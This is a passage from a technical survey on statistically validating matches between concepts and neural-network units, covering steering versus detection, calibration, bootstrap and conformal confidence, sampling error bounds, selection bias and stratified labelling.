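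The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured detection differently. Arad and colleagues' input score compares the tokens that activate a latent with the tokens it promotes, so a latent that detects baseball posts from their context could score badly. Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels instead, and kept only the 50 best matches at a time. Detection may therefore predict steering well for the strongest matches and poorly for typical latents.

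Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation of why steering fails. For a small push along a direction, they show that

change in the probability of the concept's words ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the model already gives to the concept's words. It is 0.50 when q is 50% but only 0.10 when q is 1%, so a concept that barely fits the text is hard to promote. Alignment here means the correlation between the push's effect on the output and the concept's words. If it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

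In tests with 50 concepts and four language models, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. The output was sensitive to only a few dozen directions out of thousands, and these varied with the text. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only such directions. These probes steered 17% to 118% better, depending on the model, and lost only 3% of their detection accuracy.

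That small loss is possible because many directions can detect the same concept. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two nearly perpendicular directions that both separated fake inputs from real ones almost perfectly. Their cosine similarities to the direction that changed the model's behaviour were 0.12 and −0.06. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction that detected the concept well steered the model the wrong way. Reversing such directions improved steering by up to 138%.

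The effect of an intervention also depends on which latents and layers are chosen. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true statements into SAE latents. Removing latents chosen partly by how they activated changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those closest to the probe's direction. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering usually works best in an earlier layer than the one where a concept is easiest to read, possibly because the model's next word is not yet fixed at that point.

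A unit that fails to steer the model may still be useful for flagging requests for medical advice, but someone who wants to change how the model answers those requests needs to test steering directly, including the sign of the effect.

### Success through an unused pathway

Even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't prove that the model normally uses the unit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network. The network copies its input x to two neurons, h₁ and h₃, while h₂ is always zero. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it doesn't depend on h₁.

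Consider the direction that gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂ and none to h₃. It detects x perfectly, because h₁ equals x. To swap its value from a source into a base, a researcher computes

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v·h is its value on activations h.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
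| Source, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The output changes from 0 to 1, as it should if the direction carried x. But the network normally uses h₃, which the swap didn't change. The direction picks up x from a neuron that has no effect on the output and changes the output through one that is otherwise inactive. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, including on a factual recall task.

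Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also cover some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Together, these points suggest that a successful intervention shouldn't be dismissed merely because an unused pathway could explain it, although they don't show that the direction in the tiny network is a valid match.

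Two checks expose the problem in the example. First, swapping h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect, while swapping h₃ alone changes the output to 1. Second, the earlier successful swap sets h₂ to 0.5, a value it never has on a real input. In a large network, few neurons are always zero and many directions overlap, so a researcher would have to judge how far the altered activations are from those that ordinary inputs produce.

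## Attaching a confidence to each match

A unit can pass some of these tests and fail others, so anyone who uses a match needs to know how likely it is to be correct. A similarity score is not that probability, although both run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a researcher compares 100 concepts with 10,000 latents, which makes a million pairs. Each concept has one right latent, and 50 of the 100 right pairs have a similarity of about 0.8. Only one wrong pair in 20,000 scores that high, but there are 999,900 wrong pairs, so about 50 of them do. A similarity of 0.8 therefore means a 50% chance of being correct. With more or fewer latents, the same score means something else:

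| Latents searched | Right pairs at 0.8 | Wrong pairs at 0.8 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 500 | 9% |

*CVPL* (2026), a framework for measuring how easily someone could link records in protected data, gives a formula for the chance that at least one of m wrong candidates passes the threshold in a single search. The chance is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ, where α is the probability that a given wrong candidate passes. With α at 1 in 20,000 and 10,000 wrong candidates, that is 39%. The formula assumes that candidates pass independently, which is doubtful for latents because several may respond to the same neighbouring concept. One remedy in *CVPL* is to set the threshold from the highest-scoring wrong candidate in each search, much as in the searches with shuffled labels.

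### What ontology matchers report

Many matchers compute their confidence directly from similarity scores. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026) describes a schema matcher that uses this formula:

confidence = 0.6875 × L + 0.3125 × 0.5 × (0.6 × E + 0.4 × T)

L is a language model's score for the candidate, E is the similarity of the two text embeddings, and T is the overlap in words. Even if all three are 1, the confidence is only 0.84. This confidence can rank candidates, but the formula doesn't connect it to how often matches are right. The combined ranks in *Agent-OM* (2023) have the same limitation, and the paper gives only a range, such as "at least 0.90".

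Some uses of confidence need only a rough ordering of the matches. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) uses confidence to decide which of several contradictory matches to drop. Its method removes the match with the lowest confidence, c₁, if c₁ + ε < c₂ − ε, where c₂ is the second-lowest confidence and ε is a safety margin. With ε = 0.1, the method removes a match at 0.6 if the next lowest is at 0.9, but keeps it if the next lowest is at 0.75.

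That rule is useless when every match has the same confidence. In OAEI's 2025 conference track, five of the seven systems gave every match 1.0, and only LogMap and Matcha used graded values. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues write that graded systems do best under continuous scoring, "confirming the advantage of calibrated confidence outputs". Their results support this for Matcha, which came first with an F-measure of 0.69, but not for LogMap, which scored 0.66, below four of the five systems without graded values. On average, the two graded systems scored less than 0.01 higher than the other five.

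The organisers also say graded values improved recall over the original scoring. LogMap's recall was 0.58 under both. Matcha's rose from 0.56 to 0.75, but it reached 0.77 under discrete scoring, which uses confidence only to apply a threshold. A comparison with crowd votes could not show how often matches with a given confidence are correct.

People's confidence ratings aren't dependable either. *LOUC* (2023) studied human matchers who rated their own certainty and concluded that confidence alone did not seem to be a reliable indicator.

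### Calibration

A matcher is calibrated if, among its matches with confidence p, a share p are correct. To check this, a researcher needs matches whose correctness is already known, sorts them into groups by confidence, and counts the correct ones in each group. For 100 matches, the result might be:

| Confidence | Matches | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
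| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.80 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 30 | 0.95 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. A calibrated matcher's points lie on the diagonal, and these three lie below it, so the matcher is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of matches:

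ECE = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.195

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.30.

The simplest correction replaces each confidence with the share correct in its group, so that 0.8 becomes 0.5. Temperature scaling instead adjusts a single number, the temperature T. It converts a confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)), divides by T, and converts back. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. With T = 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.67. But no temperature can correct the confidences in the table above, because the lowest group has to move from 0.6 to 0.4 and temperature scaling never moves a value across 0.5.

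Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, measured calibration on a related task, deciding whether two records describe the same product, song, publication or company. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model from 2019, on six datasets. These are the averages over five runs for four of them:

| Dataset | F1 | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Largest gap before scaling |
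|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-ACM, structured (publications) | 0.988 | 0.0041 | 0.0036 | 0.78 |
| Abt-Buy (products) | 0.908 | 0.0193 | 0.0147 | 0.93 |
| iTunes-Amazon, structured (songs) | 0.905 | 0.0391 | 0.0352 | 0.31 |
| Company | 0.828 | 0.0552 | 0.0424 | 0.54 |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE on all six datasets, by as much as 24%, and the study calls the decrease significant on four. Two other methods, which average several slightly different predictions, helped less consistently. (The abstract gives the lowest original ECE as 0.0043, but the results table has 0.0041.)

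On Abt-Buy, one group of pairs had a gap of 0.93 despite an ECE of 0.02. The model gave nearly every pair a probability close to 0 or 1, so those pairs dominate the average, and the large gaps occurred in groups with few pairs. Many of the pairs in those small groups presumably had middling probabilities, and those are the pairs a person would most want to review.

A matcher can also have a low ECE and still be uninformative. About 11% of the Abt-Buy pairs are matches, so a program that answered 0.11 for every pair would have an ECE close to zero without telling any pairs apart. Kamsteeg and colleagues make the same point with an evenly split dataset and a constant answer of 0.5.

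### Finding matches with known answers

Abt-Buy's validation set has 1,916 pairs with known answers, but someone matching concepts to a network rarely has even 40. If 20 of 40 matches with a similarity of 0.8 are correct, the true share could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. Narrowing that range to plus or minus five percentage points would take nearly 400 matches at that similarity. Labelling 10,000 more messages for one concept would make its similarity scores more precise, but the concept would still provide only one match for the calibration table.

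Nobody knows the correct concept for most hidden units, so researchers test matching methods on units whose concept is known. The most convenient are output units, each of which stands for one class. Yan and colleagues used output units in ResNet-50, a standard image network, to study how quickly similarity scores settle as the dataset grows. AUROC did much better on these units than on simulated neurons, and they suggest this is probably because output units are especially good at distinguishing their own class. Hidden units aren't trained directly to do this, so a calibration curve from output units may overstate how reliable matches for hidden units are.

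A researcher can also plant a concept, either by building artificial activations from known features, as in *SynthSAEBench*, or by training a small network to represent the concept in a chosen unit. The researcher then knows the correct match, but the planted concept may be represented more cleanly than any concept in an ordinary network.

Decoys supply matches known to be wrong. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*, estimate how many links between medical databases are false by linking real records with synthesised ones. A synthesised record belongs to no real person, so any link to it is a mistake. For a network, a decoy could be a set of labels shuffled among the inputs. If a search finds a matching unit for 70 of 100 real concepts and for 14 of 100 decoys, up to about 14 of the 70 matches could be due to chance. The real error rate could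 be higher because of near misses, such as when a unit that detects symptoms is mistaken for one that detects medical advice.

### Bootstrap confidence

The resampling method of Yan and colleagues, known as the bootstrap, can measure how stable a choice is without any known matches. The steps are the same whether the search is for a neuron's concept or a concept's unit:

1. Draw as many inputs from the probing dataset as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some inputs will appear several times and others not at all.
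2. Run the whole search on this sample and record the winner.
3. Repeat both steps K times. Each candidate's share of the wins is its bootstrap confidence.
4. Sort the candidates by wins and add them to a prediction set, starting from the top, until the set accounts for at least t of the K runs.

With K = 100 and t = 95, latents A, B, C and D might win 71, 22, 4 and 3 runs. A and B together win 93, which is less than t, so the set also includes C.

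Yan and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50 with K = 100 and two naming methods, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect names neurons using a model trained on images and text.

| | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of runs won by the top concept | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| Average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.08 | 3.11 |

Network Dissection was more stable here and tended to choose concrete concepts, while CLIP-Dissect produced names such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The order reversed on another image model, ConvNeXt-Base, where the top concept was chosen in only 27.8% of runs with Network Dissection, against 53.7% with CLIP-Dissect. Repeating the matching takes little extra computation because the network processes each input only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

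The 79.2% is a measure of stability and not of accuracy, because resampling can't separate concepts that always occur together in the dataset.

### Does the coverage guarantee hold?

Yan and colleagues also offer a theorem about how likely the prediction set is to contain the right concept. It rests on two assumptions:

- The right concept is among the candidates.
- Its true similarity to the neuron exceeds that of every other candidate by at least some margin Δ > 0.

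Either can fail in the reverse search for a unit, because the concept may have no unit or an SAE may split it between two latents that score almost equally. Δ is also unknown in practice, and the error bound depends heavily on it. For one search that scores 16,384 candidates by accuracy on 10,000 inputs, the paper's formulas give at most a 12% chance of picking the wrong candidate if Δ is 0.05, but no useful bound if Δ is 0.02.

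Writing p for that chance and k(S) for the number of runs won by members of the set S, the theorem states:

P(right concept in S) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to K − k(S) − 1

C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K, so the sum is the probability that at most K − k(S) − 1 runs are wrong. This upper limit can't be right for this argument, because if all 100 runs choose the same concept, k(S) is 100, the sum has no terms, and the guarantee is zero despite perfect agreement.

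The correct limit takes two steps to find. If the right concept is outside S, every run won by a member of S was wrong, so at least k(S) runs were wrong. The right concept must therefore be in S whenever fewer than k(S) runs are wrong, and the sum should stop at k(S) − 1. With K = 100, k(S) = 95 and p = 0.1, the printed limit gives a guarantee of 2.4%, while the corrected one gives almost 100%. (k(S) itself varies with the runs, but the fixed threshold t can replace it.)

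The appendix doesn't justify the printed limit. One step should use the probability of at least t correct runs but adds up the terms for at most t. Taken literally, this would make every run certain to be correct when t = K. The last line of the proof also swaps p and 1 − p relative to the theorem. These errors can be fixed, and the printed limit still holds but is more conservative than necessary whenever the set covers more than half of the runs.

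A more serious problem is that the runs aren't independent. The appendix defines p for a fresh dataset drawn from the whole population, then treats the K runs as independent trials with that error rate. But all the resamples come from one dataset, and if that dataset favours the wrong concept, most of the resamples probably will too. If p = 0.1, getting 95 wrong runs from 100 fresh datasets would be practically impossible, but if every resample repeated the result of the one dataset, all 100 runs would be wrong 10% of the time. Drawing more resamples wouldn't change that. The corrected formula therefore doesn't give a valid guarantee for the procedure as people would run it, though the bootstrap shares are still useful for spotting unstable matches.

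### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, also produces a set of candidates, but it learns from cases with known answers how large the set has to be. For a network, the cases would be concepts whose right units are known. Suppose there are 19 of them, and the set should contain the right unit 90% of the time:

1. For each of the 19 concepts, record the similarity of the right unit.
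2. Sort these values from highest to lowest and take the 18th, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. It might be 0.55.
3. For a new concept, put every unit with a similarity of at least 0.55 in the set.

The similarity score doesn't have to be calibrated or even good, but a poor score leads to large sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that with too few known cases, the set must include every possible answer. At 90% coverage, this happens with eight or fewer known cases.

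*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets out the symmetry condition that the method uses in place of the margin assumption. Roughly, the new case must be interchangeable with the known ones. If the 19 known concepts belong to output units and the new one to a hidden layer, we have no reason to expect them to be interchangeable, and the 90% may not hold.

The right answer also has to be among the candidates. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) applies the method to answers that a language model generates, and points out that coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which the model generated a right answer. In one test with a Gemma model, that share was 21%, so 90% coverage was impossible. When matching concepts to a network's units, adding "no match" to the candidates would avoid this limit, provided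 the known cases include concepts that no unit matches.

Even valid coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose 100 concepts each get a set, and 90 of the sets contain the right unit. Twenty sets contain a single unit, and eight of those are wrong. Someone who uses only these apparently clear cases has an error rate of 40%. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) warns that coverage doesn't carry over to the cases a user selects.

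Conformal prediction is much easier to apply to a probe's answers than to the choice of a unit. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for probes that classify statements by their truth, because a probe's raw score is not a meaningful confidence. The method gives each statement a set of possible labels. A set with one label is a confident answer, one with several is uncertain, and an empty set means that the statement is too unusual to classify. The known cases are labelled statements, which are plentiful, and the guarantee covers the label of a new statement. It would hold even if the probe had learned a shortcut, as long as new statements resembled the old ones. *ODIN* (2025) is closer to schema matching. It uses conformal sets for the tables and columns that an ambiguous question might refer to, and also needs a calibration dataset.

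### Accepting, reviewing or abstaining

With a calibrated probability, the decision depends on what each mistake costs. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) derives a rule that allows a record to remain undecided. In the simplest case, a program should accept a match only if

P(match is wrong) < cost of leaving it undecided / cost of a false match

A similar ratio sets the cutoff for rejecting a match. If a review takes one hour, a false match wastes 20 hours and a missed match wastes five, the researcher should accept matches that are more than 95% likely to be correct, answer "no match" when the likelihood is below 20%, and review the rest. In the calibration table, even the group with an average confidence of 0.95 would go to review, because only 90% of its matches were correct. If a false match wasted only eight hours, the cutoff for accepting would fall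 to 87.5% and the researcher could accept that group.

A probability cutoff is a poor guide to the false match rate if the probabilities are wrong or come from a different model. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) compared two models on California voter registers, accepting every match with a probability above 0.5. Manual checks put the false match rate at 11% for one model and 27% for the other.

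For concepts and units, the rules could be:

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Calibrated probability above the upper cutoff, and one unit in the prediction set | Accept |
| Several units in the set, or a probability between the cutoffs | Review, using inputs on which those units differ |
| Probability below the lower cutoff for every unit | Answer "no match" for the layers searched |
| No comparable matches with known answers | Abstain from giving a probability, and report the similarity and bootstrap share under those names |

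With only a few dozen known matches, sorting scores into two or three wide bands is more realistic than fitting a smooth calibration curve. *Validation of Matching* (2014) suggests checking each band separately and asking users to verify matches from a band with low precision.

An audit has to include a sample of the accepted results, particularly the "no match" ones, as well as the doubtful cases. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) used two language models to match merchants to database records and sent 367 uncertain cases to review. At least one model had the right answer in all but nine of those. Among the cases that skipped review, the two models wrongly agreed on "no match" 46 times, and lowering the confidence threshold to zero didn't change those answers.

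## Estimating and bounding the error from a sample

The chatbot unit's IoU of 0.43 was measured on a sample of 10,000 messages. A researcher usually wants to know the unit's IoU on the whole population of messages in the specification, and a different sample of 10,000 would have given a slightly different IoU.

The 0.43 is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval puts a margin around it wide enough to contain the true value for at least 95% of the samples the researcher could have drawn. This assumes the researcher picked the unit before seeing the data. A researcher who searched all 65,536 latents of an SAE and kept the best one needs either new data to test that latent or a margin that holds for all the latents at once.

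| How the researcher chose the unit | IoU at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| In advance | 0.43 ± 0.05 |
| Best of 65,536, using the same 10,000 messages | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
| Best of 65,536 on 5,000 messages, then measured on the other 5,000 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

### The margin for a single unit

Accuracy is the easiest score to bound because it is an average of independent yes-or-no results. Let Z be 1 if the unit and the label agree on a message and 0 if they don't. The true accuracy p is the average of Z over the population, and p̂ is its average over n sampled messages. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that p̂ is too high by ε or more:

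1. For any t > 0, P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) × (E[e^(t(Z − p))])ⁿ, where E means the average over the population. This step requires the messages to be independent.
2. Because Z lies between 0 and 1, E[e^(t(Z − p))] is at most e^(t²/8).
3. The limit is therefore e^(−tnε + nt²/8). It is smallest when t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

Doubling this covers errors in both directions. Setting the result equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for ε gives

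ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. With 10,000 messages, ε is 0.014, so the unit's accuracy is 0.96 ± 0.014.

Yan and colleagues treat precision, recall and IoU as accuracy on different subsets of the messages. Recall is accuracy on the messages that contain the concept, because on those messages the unit and the label agree exactly when the unit fires. Precision is accuracy on the messages where the unit fires, and IoU is accuracy on the messages where the concept is present, the unit fires, or both. The same formula applies to each metric, with n counting only the messages in its subset.

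AUROC needs a different argument because it averages over pairs of messages, and two pairs that share a message aren't independent. Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, use McDiarmid's inequality, which requires only a limit on how much any one input can change the result. With m positive and k negative examples, changing one positive's activation can move the AUROC by at most 1/m, and changing one negative's can move it by at most 1/k. The inequality then gives

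P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε² / (1/m + 1/k))

which is Hoeffding's limit with n replaced by mk/(m + k). For 500 requests and 9,500 other messages, that is 475. The 4.75 million pairs are worth only 475 independent observations in this bound.

| Score | Messages that count | Estimate | Margin, unit fixed in advance | Margin, best of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
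| Precision | 500 | 0.60 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Recall | 500 | 0.60 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| IoU | 700 | 0.43 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| AUROC | 475 | Depends on the ranking | 0.062 | 0.125 |

These formulas need counts under the square root, but the table in Yan and colleagues' paper defines those quantities as fractions of the dataset. Using fractions puts 0.07 where 700 belongs and gives a margin of ±5.1 for a score that can't exceed 1. The paper's appendix does use a count when it derives the margin for recall.

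The paper gives no formula for F1, but converting the ends of the IoU interval gives an F1 interval, because each score determines the other. An IoU between 0.38 and 0.48 means an F1 between 0.55 and 0.65. For correlation and AUPRC, Yan and colleagues found no simple formula and measured the errors by simulation.

Hoeffding's margin is usually wider than necessary because it holds for any true score. The standard approximation, 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives ±0.037 for the IoU and ±0.004 for the accuracy. This approximation can fail when the counts are small or the score is close to 0 or 1, but Hoeffding's guarantee still holds in those cases.

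Both margins assume that the messages are independent. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* had treated related observations as independent, and another 36% may have. If the 10,000 messages came from 500 users who each sent 20 nearly identical ones, they would provide little more information than 500 independent messages, and the margin for accuracy would be about ±0.06. Tokens from the same text cause the same problem. A simple precaution is to sample one message per user, or one token per text.

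If we set the threshold so that a unit fires on the top 5% of the sampled messages, whether it fires on one message depends on all the others. Setting the threshold on separate data avoids this.

### A margin that holds for every candidate

A 95% interval can fail 5% of the time, so among 65,536 intervals about 3,300 could be wrong, and a search for the highest score tends to find those that are wrong in the flattering direction. The standard correction is the union bound. The chance that at least one of m intervals fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so if each fails with probability at most δ/m, all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin becomes

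ε = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

This is Theorem 3.1 of Yan and colleagues, where m is the number of concepts because they search for the concept that matches a unit. The proof requires only independent inputs and a finite list of candidates, so it also holds when searching for the unit that matches a concept, with m as the number of units. Agarwal and colleagues had already proved the AUROC version for a choice among functions, which is the case needed here.

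Reversing the search changes which scores are reliable. Every unit's recall now depends on the same 500 requests, and no unit's IoU can depend on fewer than 500 messages, but precision has no such minimum. A latent that fires three times, always on requests, has a precision of 1 and a margin of ±1.57, so the bound doesn't narrow down its true precision. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found a similar problem when ranking latents by how much more common a token was when the latent fired. For a latent that catches every occurrence of a rare token, that ratio is the total number of tokens divided by the number of firings, so the latents that fire least rank highest.

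The IoU margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, because that number appears inside a logarithm. Trying ten thresholds for each of the 65,536 units raises the margin from 0.10 to 0.11. Trying all 733 billion sets of three from 16,384 latents gives a margin of about 0.15, if 700 messages still count toward the IoU. The formula doesn't cover a trained probe, because training chooses from infinitely many directions.

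Corollary 3.2 bounds how far the selected unit's true score can fall below the best unit's. The selected unit has the highest measured score, but each unit's measured score can be off by its own margin, so the gap is at most the sum of the two units' margins. This is about 0.22 for IoU and only 0.054 for accuracy. But a unit that never fires has an accuracy of 0.95, so the accuracy bound doesn't rule out selecting it over a perfect unit.

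Yan and colleagues tested the theory by running 1,000 simulations with 1,000 candidate concepts each and measuring how far the concept chosen from the sample fell short of the true best. As predicted, the shortfall shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. With real images, one method's name for a ResNet-50 neuron varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the dataset grew from 100 images to 50,000.

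Someone who wants a list of related units, not just the best one, can accept a few false entries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of entries that are false.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose 1,000 units all have a true IoU of 0.40. If 700 messages count toward each unit's IoU, the measured values would vary by chance around 0.40 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest measured IoU would be about 0.46, but the unit with that score would average 0.40 on new messages.

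*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly adopt the best of several changes to themselves, gives a formula for this effect:

average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor κ grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.5 for 100 to 3.2 for 1,000. In the example, h² is zero, so the overstatement is the full 0.06. If the amount of noise were the same but real differences accounted for half the variance, the overstatement would be about 0.04.

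A single candidate can have the same problem if the researcher reports it only when it passes a cutoff. A unit whose true score lies one standard error below the cutoff will sometimes pass by luck, and when it does, its measured score is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. For the chatbot unit's IoU, 1.5 standard errors would be 0.03.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the underlying mistake circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to test it. The wide margin from the union bound makes the result valid, but the estimate itself is still too high.

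### Measuring on new data

The usual remedy is to choose the unit on some of the data and measure it on the rest, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* ranks latents on one set of events and tests the leading candidates on another. When the chatbot messages are split in half, about 350 in the second half count towards the IoU, and the margin of error is ±0.07. This margin needs no correction for the 65,536 candidates, because only one of them is measured on the second half.

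At 95% confidence, splitting the data evenly gives a narrower margin than the union bound when there are more than 40 candidates, and any search through an SAE has far more than that. Halving the data doubles the square of the margin, while the union bound over m candidates multiplies it by ln(40m)/ln(40), which exceeds 2 when m exceeds 40.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of separation when choosing prompts for a language model. On a set of mathematics questions, a method that reports scores from held-out data was off by less than 0.1 percentage points at each of four budgets. Scoring the winning prompt on the data used to select it gave overly optimistic results.

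Splitting the sample makes the choice of winner less reliable. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes how far the winner's measured score exceeds its true score from how far the winner falls short of the best candidate. Held-out data give an estimate of the first. Using more data for selection helps reduce the second, and selecting with 5,000 messages instead of 10,000 raises the possible shortfall in IoU from 0.22 to 0.32.

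Measuring several finalists on the second half and reporting the best brings the bias back. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes this point about language model leaderboards, where the top score benefits from luck even if every model is evaluated only once, on the same new test. With 20 finalists, the corrected IoU margin on the second half is ±0.10, so splitting the data is no better than measuring on all of it.

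### Rare concepts

Recall depends only on the inputs that contain the concept, so a large dataset can still say very little about it.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Positives among 10,000 | Margin for recall | Random inputs needed for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | ±0.06 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 100 | ±0.14 | 74,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | ±0.43 | 740,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | No information | 7.4 million |

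Estimating a unit's recall to within ±0.05 takes about 740 positive examples, however rare the concept is. If the unit was chosen as the best of 65,536, it takes about 3,000. Less conservative methods help only a little. For example, if a unit fires on nine of ten positives, the exact binomial interval for its recall runs from 0.55 to nearly 1.

Yan and colleagues simulated five scores for a concept that appears in 5% of inputs and for one that appears in 0.1%. Accuracy converged fastest for both. For the more common concept, AUROC came next, ahead of IoU, precision and recall, although its theoretical margin is the widest of the five. This is probably because the simulated unit either fires or doesn't. If ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of negatives on which it doesn't fire, so an error in recall shifts AUROC by only half as much.

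For the rare concept, estimates of AUROC and recall were much less accurate than estimates of precision and IoU. The paper suggests that in such cases researchers switch to a score whose estimate converges with fewer inputs. However, the simulated unit's true precision and IoU were both only 0.018. With 10,000 inputs, the measured precision would typically be within about 0.012 of the true value, an error that is small in absolute terms but two thirds of that value. Switching to precision also leaves the recall as uncertain as before.

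### Choosing which inputs to label

Running a network on a million messages is cheap, and labelling them is not. Ontology researchers faced a similar imbalance in 2006, when five matchers proposed 31,112 different correspondences between two agricultural vocabularies and a volunteer could reliably judge only a few hundred a day. Van Hage, Isaac and Aleksovski (2007), in *Sample Evaluation of Ontology-Matching Systems*, divided the correspondences into three groups, or strata:

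| Stratum | Correspondences | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Names of organisms | 18,399 | 18,399 |
| Biology and chemistry | 2,403 | 250 |
| Everything else | 10,310 | 650 |

A simple rule settled most of the organism names, so the researchers could check all of them. To estimate precision over the whole set, they multiplied each stratum's precision by its share of the correspondences and added the results. This corrected for organism names being heavily overrepresented in the judged sample. They calculated that a difference between two matchers had to reach 3.8 percentage points to be significant, but their formula omits the strata's weights, and the standard formula gives about 1.9 points.

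Small strata still give wide margins of error. For the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative's *Evaluation related to Conference track* (2008), the organisers judged 50 correspondences from each confidence band, which gave a margin of ±0.14. The systems' margins overlapped, so the organisers couldn't say which performed best.

For a network, the unit's own activation is an obvious way to form strata. Suppose a researcher has a million messages, a unit that fires on 2,000 of them, and a cheap keyword filter for medical language:

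| Stratum | Messages | Labelled | Requests found | Estimated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 2,000 | 400 | 180 | 900 |
| Unit silent, filter matches | 10,000 | 400 | 8 | 200 |
| Neither | 988,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The precision is 180/400, or 0.45 ± 0.07. Estimating it this well without strata would have taken about 200,000 random labels. The estimated recall is 900/1,100, or 0.82, but it is much less certain. Finding no requests among 400 messages from the last stratum is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3/400. Since that stratum has 988,000 messages, it could contain 7,400 missed requests, which would lower the recall to 0.11. Ruling out more than 100 missed requests would take about 30,000 labels in the last stratum, all of them negative. Stratifying by activation therefore greatly reduces the number of labels needed to estimate precision, but estimating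 recall still takes many labels unless the researcher has independent grounds for trusting the filter.

Importance sampling gives each input its own probability of being picked, instead of grouping inputs into strata. If an input was ten times as likely to be picked as under random sampling, it counts a tenth as much in the estimate. Oikarinen and colleagues used this method in their crowd-sourcing study and needed about 30 times fewer labels than with random sampling to estimate a correlation equally well. With the 90 images and two raters mentioned earlier, they expected the estimate to be off by 12% to 16% of its value. They gave every image at least a tiny chance of being picked, because the weighting can't correct for images that had no chance. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) also updates the probabilities as labels arrive, for tasks where at most one input in a million is positive.

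### What the margin leaves out

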